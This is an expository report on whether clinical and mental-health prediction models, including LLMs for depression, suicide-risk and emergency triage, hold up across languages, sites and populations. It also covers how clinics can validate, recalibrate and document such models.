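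The more basic weakness is that no native speaker or clinician read the dialogues. The judges can only tell whether one Bengali-speaking patient sounds more depressed than another. If the patients all describe their feelings as Americans do, but in Bengali, the judges could score 66 out of 66 and the dataset would still be useless for finding depressed people in Bangladesh.

### Calls to a Lebanese helpline

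*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) used real calls to Lebanon's national suicide-prevention helpline. During calls, operators ask a standard set of questions, the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. The researchers counted a call as high-risk if the caller had thought of a method, had some intention to act or had a plan. Speech recognition on the helpline's own computers transcribed the recordings in Arabic, and software removed names. An LLM then translated every transcript into English.

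They compared AceGPT-v2, a model built for Arabic, on the original text with Llama 3.3, a general model, on the translation. Both have 70 billion parameters and are older open models. The test set had 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk. The reported F1 scores imply these counts:

| Text and model | High-risk calls found, of 18 | False alarms, of 42 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, AceGPT-v2, instructions only | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
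| Arabic, AceGPT-v2, fine-tuned on 237 local calls | 12 | 3 | 0.91 |
| English translation, Llama 3.3, instructions only | 11 | 6 | 0.85 |
| English translation, Llama 3.3, fine-tuned on 237 local calls | 16 | 6 | 0.93 |

The third row is the best argument in this section that large language models remove the problem, because a general model with no Lebanese training data ranked the calls well from a machine translation. The first row is a reason for caution, because a model made for the callers' language output "no" 60 times. Labelled local calls also improved both models, although an LLM was supposed to make them unnecessary. With those calls, Llama identified five more high-risk callers with no additional false alarms.

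Translation did not reduce the best performance, whereas in the earlier evaluation LLMs did better on original Arabic texts than on English translations. The Arabic and English rows also use different models, though, and the fine-tuned models differ by only four callers. Ma and colleagues dropped 29 of 438 calls from both versions because the translation was incomplete or garbled, which a helpline could not do.

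The models were much worse at identifying the milder category, callers who wished to be dead or had suicidal thoughts without a method. Given only instructions, AceGPT-v2 found 5 of 39 such calls and Llama found 15. The results for high-risk calls are probably better than they would be in other settings, because the operator asks about plans and methods during the call, and many transcripts will therefore contain the answers on which the label is based. A patient who talks to a doctor about headaches has not been asked those questions.

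### One detail in an emergency record

LLMs can also reproduce habits of the people who write about patients. Philip Jarrett and colleagues tested this in "Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization", published in *npj Digital Medicine*. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the design. The researchers took records from emergency departments at Stanford and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and paired patients whose condition looked equally severe on arrival. They asked three open-source LLMs which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. With neutral records, all three chose the higher-risk patient far more often than by chance. The researchers then added a detail and asked again.

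Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that the team ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient who later got worse as a frequent visitor turned the models' choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and this harmful shift appeared in every model and at both hospitals. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies turned the choice away in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

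These are the highest figures for any model and hospital, and results varied widely between models. They still matter for mental health, because a psychiatric history is little help in predicting whether someone with chest pain is about to collapse. The effect most likely comes from the text the models learned from, since human staff are known to take patients with a psychiatric history less seriously.

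Stigmatizing phrases did 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harm than neutral ones. Part of this difference may be due to content rather than tone, since one pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describe patients in different medical situations. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intolerance* that stigmatizing language in clinical notes also skews the decisions of frontier LLMs.

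Sex had a large effect in another test. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models from 2026 the same patient, with a persistent headache, morning nausea and disturbed vision, and varied only age and sex. The share of answers that sent the patient to an emergency room was:

| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
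| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

At age 65 the difference disappeared. For young women, the models diagnosed a form of raised pressure in the skull that is more common in women of childbearing age, while for men they kept a tumour among the possible diagnoses. The models were right about prevalence but wrong to base urgency on the most likely diagnosis alone, because a doctor judging urgency must also consider what happens if that diagnosis is wrong. All 630 trials were variations on a single case, so these percentages don't measure the models' general bias against women.

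### Distress detection in general chatbots

Many people in distress are never assessed by a clinical classifier but do write to a chatbot. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reviews tests of older models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The chatbots mostly agreed with clinicians about very low and very high risk but were unreliable in between. The Lebanese models had the same difficulty with the milder category.

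More recent reports describe better detection. *Chatbots Are Getting Better at Spotting Suicide Risk* (International Business Times, 2026) covers a study with more than 50,000 simulated conversations, which found progress but significant gaps. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help, and high sensitivity does little for users if no action follows.

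In a test published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, the consumer product ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, and its crisis messages appeared inconsistently when users described suicidal thoughts, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. Race and gender had no significant effect, but playing down the symptoms made a less urgent recommendation more likely, with an odds ratio of 11.7. That would raise a 10% chance of such a recommendation to 57%. The test did not compare cultures, but one inference is that a chatbot could do worse in places where people commonly play down psychological distress, even if it does not react to nationality.

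Such tests depend on who the simulated users are. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes VERA-MH, an open-source test in which one LLM plays the user and another the chatbot. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles that differ in age, gender, ethnicity, level of risk and how openly the user talks about it. The researchers generated 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the simulated user to write in Bengali would be an easy way to produce a Bengali version, but Xu and Abdullah found this method inadequate.

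*Between Help and Harm* instead uses 2,252 examples selected from messages in 12 public datasets, and defines six categories of crisis. Public data have a different drawback, because the same messages may be in an LLM's pretraining text.

A list of supported languages does not show how well a model works in each one. Qwen3Guard, the guard model that covers 119 languages, may detect threats of suicide well in all of them or in only a few. Users would need to know how many people in crisis the system misses and how many false alarms it raises in each language and country, as judged by people who live there.

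### How often researchers look for bias

*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, 2026) reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental-health conditions. Most used models descended from BERT, so the review describes the field before the current models. In total, 153 studies (76.1%) used English, and about half of those did not state the language. Only 76 studies had an author with a medical affiliation.

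Bleuze divides the making of a classifier into five steps: choosing the problem, collecting data, defining the outcome, developing the model, and what happens after deployment. A total of 164 studies contained at least one remark on bias or clinical usefulness, usually about the data. Only 45 contained one about the definition of the outcome, and 31 about deployment. The cases of medical cost and self-reported diagnoses show how much can go wrong in defining the outcome. Forty-one studies (20.4%) covered three or more steps, and five covered all of them. These figures are generous, because a sentence in the limitations counts as a mention. A study could be counted for noting that its data were all in English, even if it never tested another language.

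### Do the gaps shrink as models improve?

In Xu and Abdullah's test, the gaps between English and the other languages were smaller for the stronger models. GPT-4o-mini ordered two to six fewer pairs correctly in the other languages than in English, while Llama 3.1-8B ordered up to 28 fewer. If that pattern holds, current models should do even better in Bengali and Hindi. But the models also had different developers and training, and neither this study nor the Lebanese one compared successive versions of the same model.

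Wong's results are a reason for caution. All three models were recent, yet the difference between women and men ranged from 23 to 90 percentage points. Better general ability evidently does not remove every such gap, and the medical knowledge that comes with it may create one.

Reports that chatbots are improving overall don't show whether the problem is gone. Suppose a model detects 80% of people in crisis who write in English and 50% of those who write in another language, and its successor detects 95% and 65%. Both groups are better off, but the gap is still 30 percentage points, and people who write in the other language have gone from 2.5 times to seven times as likely to be missed as those who write in English.

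To measure this, researchers would have to run each new version on the same conversations, written by native speakers and labelled by local clinicians. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) includes some suitable datasets, covering depression and suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Thai, and compares LLMs on original and machine-translated text. The general practice could try an LLM cheaply, but its doctors would still have to check the model's answers against diagnoses of their own patients, and repeat the check whenever the developer replaced the model.

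## How can a clinic find out whether a model works for its own patients, and can a failing model be repaired?

The general practice has thousands of old records but few reliable diagnoses of depression. The records alone can't show whether the specialist clinic's classifier suits the practice's patients.

### Why records without diagnoses are not enough

Only diagnoses can reveal concept shift, in which the same answers go with a different rate of depression. Suppose practices A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom report tiredness and broken sleep. A model gives these 200 a score of 0.60 and flags them, and it gives everyone else a low score. At practice A, 120 of the 200 are depressed, so the score is right. Practice B has many new parents and night-shift workers, and only 40 of its 200 are depressed. A flag is therefore right 60% of the time at A and 20% of the time at B. But any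 method that uses only the answers, the scores and the number of flags must give the same estimate of accuracy for both practices, because these are identical.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that researchers who know nothing about a classifier can work out its accuracy on unlabelled patients only if the training data, the new inputs and the assumed type of shift together leave one possible P(y | x) for the new population. Every estimate made without labels therefore depends on an assumption about the shift. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) points out that nobody can verify such an assumption without labels from the new population.

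Unlabelled records can still give an early warning. A sudden change in the patients' average age or the share of missing answers is worth investigating. But many changes are harmless, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) observes that most research detects shifts without assessing whether they affect performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tries to address this with D3M, which tracks disagreement between models instead of changes in the inputs, so that a harmless change is less likely to raise an alarm. Its guarantee holds only under certain assumptions about the shift, and D3M could not distinguish practice A from practice B, because their inputs are the same.

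### Comparing the patients and the records

A clinic can start a local test by comparing its patients with the developer's description of the training population, including their age, sex, language, severity of illness and how they came to the clinic. This takes little effort and sometimes answers the question. If the developer trained the model only on adults and the clinic wants to screen teenagers, it needs a different model or new evidence that this one works for teenagers.

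The comparison should also cover how staff create the records. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, pain and similar variables, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital details such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. In another study they cite, the recorded share of ovarian tumour patients on hormonal therapy varied from about 0 to 20%, depending largely on which clinician asked.

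A clinic can also make the comparison statistically, by training a "membership model" to tell local patients from the original ones. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the model can't tell the two groups apart. *The MAGENTA Model for Individual Prediction of In-Hospital Mortality* reports a membership AUC of 0.65 for two groups of patients with chronic lung disease, which it describes as a moderate difference. The mortality model had an AUC of 0.82 in the original group and 0.75 in the new one.

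A membership model requires the original patients' data, which a practice will rarely have. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose that the developer instead train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs records poorly when they are unlike those it was trained on. The practice could therefore use it to separate patients who resemble the original ones from those who don't, without seeing the original data.

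Once outcomes are known, this split helps explain a bad result. If the model fails only on unfamiliar patients, its training data probably included too few people like them. Failure on familiar patients is more worrying because it suggests overfitting or concept shift, as at practice B. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts death after heart-valve implantation in the Netherlands. In several tests, the model did poorly overall but matched its internal validation performance for some groups of patients. In other tests, an acceptable overall result hid a serious weakness in one group.

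### Running the model silently

The practice can then run the model in "silent mode", where it scores real patients during normal work but staff don't see the scores. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, recommend this before any model influences care. A silent run also exposes practical problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* advises hospitals to check for missing data and delays, and to count how often the model is used on patients it was not built for.

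Hiding the scores from doctors during the test keeps the scores from influencing their diagnoses. A doctor who sees a flag may ask more questions and diagnose depression more often, which would make the model look better than it is. A model that predicts future events can instead look worse than it is. Van Calster and colleagues note that if flagged patients receive effective treatment, some of the predicted events will not happen, and the model will seem to overestimate the risk.

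*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer reported checking the model's output against the clinical facts at the site. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials yet. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Project CANAIRI is developing some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would eventually like to make the trials mandatory.

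### Finding out who is depressed

Someone who doesn't know the model's scores has to interview patients to supply the labels. Using the PHQ-9 would be cheaper, but it would only test how well the model predicts the results of a questionnaire. The interview findings can't all be withheld from the patients' clinicians until the study ends, because a patient who mentions suicidal thoughts needs help before then.

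A clinic that interviews only the flagged patients can measure the model's positive predictive value but not its sensitivity. In the earlier example, with 1,000 patients and a prevalence of 3%, the model flags 121 people, 24 of whom are depressed, and misses 6 depressed patients among the other 879. A random sample of 200 of those 879 would include one or two of the missed patients on average. The estimated sensitivity would be 100% if the sample included none of them and about 65% if it included three. The clinic would do better to interview a larger share of the patients who scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely, and then weight the results to represent all patients.

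### What to calculate

The practice can start with AUC. A lower AUC than the developer reported doesn't always mean that the model has got worse, because AUC also depends on the mix of patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite tests of 104 cardiovascular disease models. The median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the AUC in new data to 0.68, so the mix of patients accounted for about a third of the drop.

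To check calibration, the practice fits a line between the model's scores and the outcomes:

logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_old)

Here p_old is the model's score, p_new is the corrected probability, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If the model is well calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. When b is 1, a negative a means the scores are too high. A b below 1 means they are too extreme. In the validation of MAGENTA, b was 0.54. If a were 0, a score of 90% would then correspond to a true risk of about 77%.

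The practice should also calculate the positive predictive value and then repeat all these calculations for groups such as men and women, older and younger patients, and speakers of different languages.

### How many patients a test needs

The calculations by group are where most local tests run out of patients. Suppose a group contains 20 depressed patients and the model flags 16 of them, for a sensitivity of 0.80. A standard formula for the 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is:

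(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.80, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 0.58 to 0.92. The model might find anywhere from little more than half to nearly all of the depressed patients in this group. The table shows how slowly the interval shrinks as n grows.

| Depressed patients in the group | 95% interval around 0.80 | Patients needed at 3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
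| 20 | 0.58–0.92 | 667 |
| 100 | 0.71–0.87 | 3,333 |
| 200 | 0.74–0.85 | 6,667 |

Comparing groups is even harder, because a study needs about 80 depressed patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.60. If Romanian speakers make up a tenth of a practice's patients and 3% of those speakers are depressed, the practice would have to test nearly 27,000 patients to find 80 depressed Romanian speakers. If it tests a thousand patients and finds no significant difference between groups, it has learned almost nothing about how well the model works for small groups.

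Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that external validation needs at least 100 to 200 people in the rarer outcome category. A smaller study can meet its calculated sample-size requirement and still estimate a model's performance imprecisely. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of heart complications in Kawasaki disease, calculated that it needed 33 cases and had 43, but the 95% interval for the model's AUC ran from 0.61 to 0.77.

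### Setting a threshold and deciding

The practice then has to decide whether the flags are worth having. Decision curve analysis compares the cases found with the false alarms, using a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of depressed patients flagged, FP is the number of false alarms, and N is the number of patients. The doctors choose t, the lowest probability of depression at which they would want to follow a patient up. A t of 10% means they would accept nine false alarms to find one case, so each false alarm counts as a ninth of a case.

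The model finds 24 cases and raises 97 false alarms, so its net benefit at a t of 10% is equivalent to finding about 13 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Following up all 1,000 patients would have a net benefit of minus 78. At a t of 20%, each false alarm counts as a quarter of a case, and the model's net benefit is slightly below zero. So this model at this threshold is worth using only if the doctors accept more than about four false alarms for each depressed patient it finds.

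The practice can repeat the calculation for other thresholds and choose the best one. Preferably, it would then confirm that choice on new patients, because a threshold may come out best among 20 depressed patients by chance. If no threshold gives a useful result, the practice can try to repair the model or do without it.

### Keeping watch

A model that tests well at first can become less accurate over time. In a study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, kidney injury models developed on American veterans' records from 2003 kept an AUC of about 0.75 until 2012 but increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury became less common.

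*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury across more than 370,000 cases at two German hospitals. The models' AUCs didn't change significantly from year to year. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but net benefit stayed about the same at the relevant thresholds. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed these shifts, but withdrawing the models because of them would have been unnecessary.

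The practice can easily monitor the number of alerts, which can change quickly. The same paper cites a hospital that switched off its sepsis model after the alert rate more than doubled during the COVID-19 pandemic. The practice can also track the model's positive predictive value with little extra work, because its doctors will assess flagged patients anyway. If 24 of 121 flagged patients are depressed, the 95% interval is 14–28%, narrow enough to reveal a large decline. To notice a rise in missed cases, the practice would have to keep interviewing a sample of unflagged patients.

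*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice, so how well they do this is largely unknown.

### Should local tests replace external validation?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They want more external validation in many places to show how much performance varies, and then a local test wherever someone plans to use the model. They question some journals' demand that every new model come with one external validation, because it may tempt researchers to report a single favourable result.

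Youssef and colleagues go further and would replace external validation, which they consider insufficient and perhaps unnecessary, with "recurring local validation", a test at each site before use and at regular intervals afterwards. Their main example is a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73–0.83 from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60–0.64. Epic then announced that it would fit the next version to each site's patients. Youssef and colleagues also argue that many models rely on inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order. They would therefore want an explanation if a model of readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

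The Epic case shows that a model's good results at three health systems are weak evidence that it will work at a fourth. External validation by other researchers exposed the problem, and hospitals that could not test the model themselves could learn from those studies.

The strongest reason to keep external validation is that small sites can't produce enough evidence on their own. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) examined three hospitals in Tennessee that use the same model to predict unplanned readmissions. Recalibrating the model at each site requires roughly 14,000 to 16,500 patients under statistical guidelines. The large urban hospital had 42,303, but the two smaller hospitals, in mostly rural areas, had only 3,187 and 905.

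Hospitals also differ in how much staff and money they have. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that among American hospitals using such models in 2024, 70.7% checked the accuracy of most or all of them, 56.9% checked for bias, and 58.1% monitored them once they were in use. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study in which well-resourced health systems evaluated their models significantly more often than rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. If every site had to rely on its own tests, the hospitals with fewer resources would know the least about the models they use.

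A small local test can also mislead. Suppose a model has found 80% of depressed patients at ten similar practices, but finds only 13 of 20, or 65%, at the general practice. The interval for the local result runs from 43% to 82%, which includes 80%, so the lower figure may be due to chance. Without the external results, the practice might reject a useful model. Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data can be valuable, and that two sites with similar patients may have very different workflows. Those are good reasons to run a local test, but not to ignore evidence from elsewhere when the local test is too small to settle the question.

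### A new threshold or recalibration

The possible repairs differ in the data they need and in the faults they can correct.

| Repair | Local data needed | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Diagnoses, or the prevalence if the shift is purely one of prevalence | Poor ranking of patients |
| Recalibration | The same | Poor ranking of patients |
| Fine-tuning | Diagnoses, often hundreds | Errors in the local diagnoses |
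| Training on many sites | None | Whatever is peculiar to the new site |
| Features meant to hold across sites | None, or unlabelled records | Concept shift that the training sites don't show |
| Abstaining on unfamiliar cases | None | Errors on patients who look familiar |

Whichever repair the clinic chooses, it has to test the repaired model on patients whose data it didn't use for the repair, so it has fewer patients for each step.

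A new threshold changes only how many patients the model flags. It suits models like the German appendicitis ones. Marcinkevičs and colleagues found that both sensitivity and specificity for the diagnosis were lower in Düsseldorf at the old threshold of 0.50. A different threshold could raise one at the expense of the other, but it could not restore the AUC.

Recalibration replaces each score with p_new from the formula above. It works best when the model ranks patients in the new population about as well as it did in the original one. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Its AUC was 0.708 originally and 0.718 in 100 new patients, but its scores were too high, with a b close to 1 and an a of −1.04. Recalibrating with these values turns a predicted risk of 50% into 26%. *Development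 and external validation of a parsimonious lactate-to-diastolic blood pressure ratio model* advises hospitals to use its septic shock mortality model only for ranking patients until they have recalibrated it locally.

If only the prevalence of the disease differs, a clinic can recalibrate a model without diagnoses for its own patients. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* tested this on 30 medical image tasks. The researchers reweighted the old calibration data to match the expected prevalence, then fitted both a scale and a shift for the scores. This lowered the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%, and it still worked when the prevalence estimate was slightly off. Temperature scaling, which fits only a scale, was not enough. Like the odds correction, the method assumes that the disease looks the same in both places, and the researchers still consider a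 test on real local data indispensable.

Brown and colleagues studied recalibration at two small hospitals that had too few patients for the ordinary method. Using only local data moved the hospitals' scores closer to the truth on average, but the results varied more from year to year. Pooling these data with those of a third, urban hospital gave almost the same correction as using the urban hospital's data alone, because that hospital supplied 88–97% of the patients. They then drew repeatedly from the local records until they reached the recommended sample size. This helped the hospital with 3,187 patients, but not the one with 905.

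In a separate simulation with intensive-care data, artificial patients generated by neural networks improved calibration the most. But neither copied nor artificial patients add new facts about who was readmitted, so a hospital should not treat them as a substitute for the missing evidence. A very small site may do better to estimate only a and leave b at 1, because this takes less data.

### Fine-tuning and training on many sites

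Fine-tuning can change how a model ranks cases. Fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled posts recovered about half of the AUC that Pall and Yadav's models had lost on new platforms. The appendicitis models gained less when Marcinkevičs and colleagues retrained them with most of the Düsseldorf data. The random forest's AUC rose only slightly for diagnosis, fell from 0.85 to 0.83 for surgery, and stayed at 0.75 for complicated appendicitis. Only about 60 children were left for testing, so none of these changes can be distinguished from chance.

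Like the original training, fine-tuning copies any systematic mistakes in the labels, and a test against the same doctors' diagnoses won't reveal them.

Training on many sites gives a model more kinds of patients and records to learn from. In their review of radiology, Suleman and colleagues report that this improved results on external scans, and that adding artificial images to the training data raised one model's external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933. But pooling sites can create shortcuts when prevalence differs between them, as in the pneumonia data, and pooling four psychiatric trials did not help predict outcomes in the fifth. Van Calster and colleagues advise developers to use the same definitions at every site and to hold out each site in turn for testing, which shows how much results vary between sites.

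### Features meant to hold across sites

Some training methods try to keep a model from relying on differences between sites or periods. Adversarial training, for example, adjusts the model's internal representations of patients to make it harder for a second network to identify each patient's site. Other methods match the average and spread of these representations across sites or periods, or select features that predict the outcome in the same way everywhere.

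Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested several of these methods on changes over time. They used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to predict death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. Models trained on patients from 2008–2010 lost most on sepsis, where their AUC in 2017–2019 was 0.090 lower than that of models trained on patients from those later years. The researchers translated the sepsis results into numbers for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alarm at a predicted risk of 10%:

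| Training data | Test period | Missed, of 11 | False alarms, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, adversarial training with 1,500 unlabelled later patients | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Ordinary training on more recent data gave most of the improvement, and the adversarial method added almost nothing. Across all four outcomes, the special methods were sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than ordinary training on the same years. The best settings found in tuning were usually those at which the methods had little effect.

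One reason such methods can fail is that they may remove real differences in illness. The specialist clinic's model flags 310 of 1,000 patients at the clinic. If training made the general practice's patients indistinguishable to the model from the clinic's, it would flag about 310 of 1,000 there too. At most 30 of those flagged could be depressed, so at least 280 would be false alarms, instead of 97. Guo and colleagues cite work showing that matching methods fail when the outcome rate changes or when the features relate differently to the outcome.

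Some attempts at repair have helped. Adversarial training improved results on the Dutch teenagers' forum posts, but the researchers also had labelled posts from that forum. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* cites a study in which methods of this kind helped predict diabetic patients' readmissions at other hospitals. Pretraining may be more promising. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* describes models that learn from large numbers of unlabelled health records before researchers adapt them to a task. These models held up better over time.

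### Fairness corrections at a new hospital

Similar methods can reduce differences in a model's errors between groups of patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a correction still works at another hospital. According to the study's 2023 preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, they trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from Boston and tested them on images from other American hospitals and from Spain and Vietnam.

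The corrections worked at the home hospital. The share of enlarged-heart cases that ordinary models missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Several methods nearly closed this gap without lowering the AUC much. However, among models that identify X-rays with no disease, those with smaller gaps in errors between the groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

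The models with the highest AUC in the population they were trained on usually also had the highest AUC in other populations, but the fairest models often did not remain the fairest. The researchers compared 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five of them, models that were fairer in the training population tended to be less fair in other populations, and in three more, fairness in the training population had only a weak positive relation to fairness in other populations.

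In one example, a model trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays without disease wrongly cleared sick women and sick men there at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, and the gap grew to 3.2 points. Removing the gap at Stanford could not have prevented this increase, because it came from the move, which affected women more than men.

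Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a model when data from the new hospital are unavailable. Among models with a good AUC, those whose internal representations contained the least information about age, sex or race had smaller gaps between groups at new sites, on average, than those with the smallest gaps where they were trained. Adversarial training to remove this information gave the best average result. This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who measured accuracy over time rather than these gaps. A hospital would still have to test a model on its own patients, since an average over 42 tests does not predict the result at any one site.

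### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

A clinic can also set up a model to withhold scores for patients unlike those it was trained on and leave them to a doctor. Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend flagging such patients when the model's accuracy falls sharply as patients become less similar to the training group. Flagging requires no local diagnoses, but the practice needs them to check whether the unfamiliar patients are the ones the model gets wrong. The method would not help at practice B, because the tired new parents give the same answers as the clinic's depressed patients and so would not be flagged.

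Abstaining can also make results look better than they are. Suppose the model does not score 150 of the general practice's 1,000 patients, including 10 of the 30 who are depressed, and correctly identifies 18 of the other 20. Its sensitivity is 90% among the patients it scores, but only 60% among all the depressed patients. If most of the 150 are pregnant women or speakers of another language, the practice still needs another way to assess them, and it should report how many patients were not scored.

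## What should developers document about the data and the limits of use?

A clinic can compare its patients with the training population only if the developer has described that population. If the general practice asked the specialist clinic's developer for a description and was told only that the classifier "performed well on clinical data but may not generalise", its doctors still couldn't make the comparison.

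Developers should document who was in the training and test data, how those people came to be included and how staff recorded their information. The description should cover age, sex, language and severity of illness. It should also give the share who were depressed, which helps doctors work out what a flag would mean given the prevalence of depression among their own patients. Developers should also state how people were labelled as depressed, since a questionnaire and a psychiatric interview can give different results for the same patient.

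Even a short description of the training data can help users judge whether a classifier suits their patients. Many depression classifiers were trained on the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, the American collection described earlier. According to Bleuze, its participants were veterans of the US armed forces and volunteers who responded to online advertisements in California, and 397 of the 621 interviews are tagged "distressed". A practice in Leeds could conclude from this alone that a good result on these interviews is weak evidence of how well a classifier would work for its own patients. Yet Bleuze notes that the extended version of the collection still lacks documentation.

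### Where the data came from and whose words they contain

Manufacturers supply electronic components with datasheets that describe their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes the same for data. It lists questions for a dataset's creators to answer, from why they made the dataset to how they will maintain it.

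Several of these questions concern the population the data came from. If the dataset is a sample, what larger group was it drawn from, and how did the creators check that it represents that group? Which subpopulations does it contain, and in what proportions? When were the data collected, and did people report the information themselves or was it inferred? The specialist clinic's developer might answer that the data cover patients who were referred by a doctor between 2021 and 2023 and completed the intake form in English. The general practice would then know that the data leave out people who were never referred and people who couldn't complete the form.

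Language data need more detailed documentation. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed that the creators of a text or speech collection write a companion document recording which variety of a language the collection contains, who the speakers and annotators were, and in what situation people spoke or wrote. A *datastatement template* based on their scheme includes the speakers' first languages and whether any have disordered speech, because both affect how people express themselves. In *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) added headings for a dataset's limitations and maintenance.

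For counselling data, the setting in which conversations were produced may matter as much as who the speakers were. Documentation of the setting would let readers know whether the "clients" were patients, actors in teaching videos or a language model.

According to Bender (2020), gaps in the training data affect where people can appropriately use a system, while gaps in the test data affect what anyone can claim about its performance. Developers therefore have to describe both datasets. For example, a classifier trained on adults of all ages but tested only on students might work well for pensioners, but nobody could claim that it does without testing it on them.

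The STANDING Together recommendations apply the same thinking to health data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the recommendations, which drew on contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who create datasets and 11 are for people who use them to develop or test a model.

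Dataset creators should list the groups in the data and any they know to be missing, and say why those groups are missing. They should explain who chose the labels and how, and point out labels at high risk of bias, such as cost used as a stand-in for need. They should also report how many people's details they recorded as "unknown" or "other".

Developers should decide before testing which groups might fare worse, and report results for each with a measure of uncertainty. If they have no data on a group, they should say so. They should also report any mismatch between the dataset's purpose and the model's. Data from a drug trial, for example, cover only patients who met the trial's entry criteria, so a model trained on them for ordinary practice would reflect the same selection.

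### What the model is for and how it performs by group

Developers can train many models on one dataset, so a clinic also needs a document about the model it is considering. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record in which developers state the intended uses and users, the uses they rule out, the decision threshold, and performance broken down by group and by combinations of groups. "Model facts" labels give clinicians similar information on a single page, with directions and warnings like those on a drug label.

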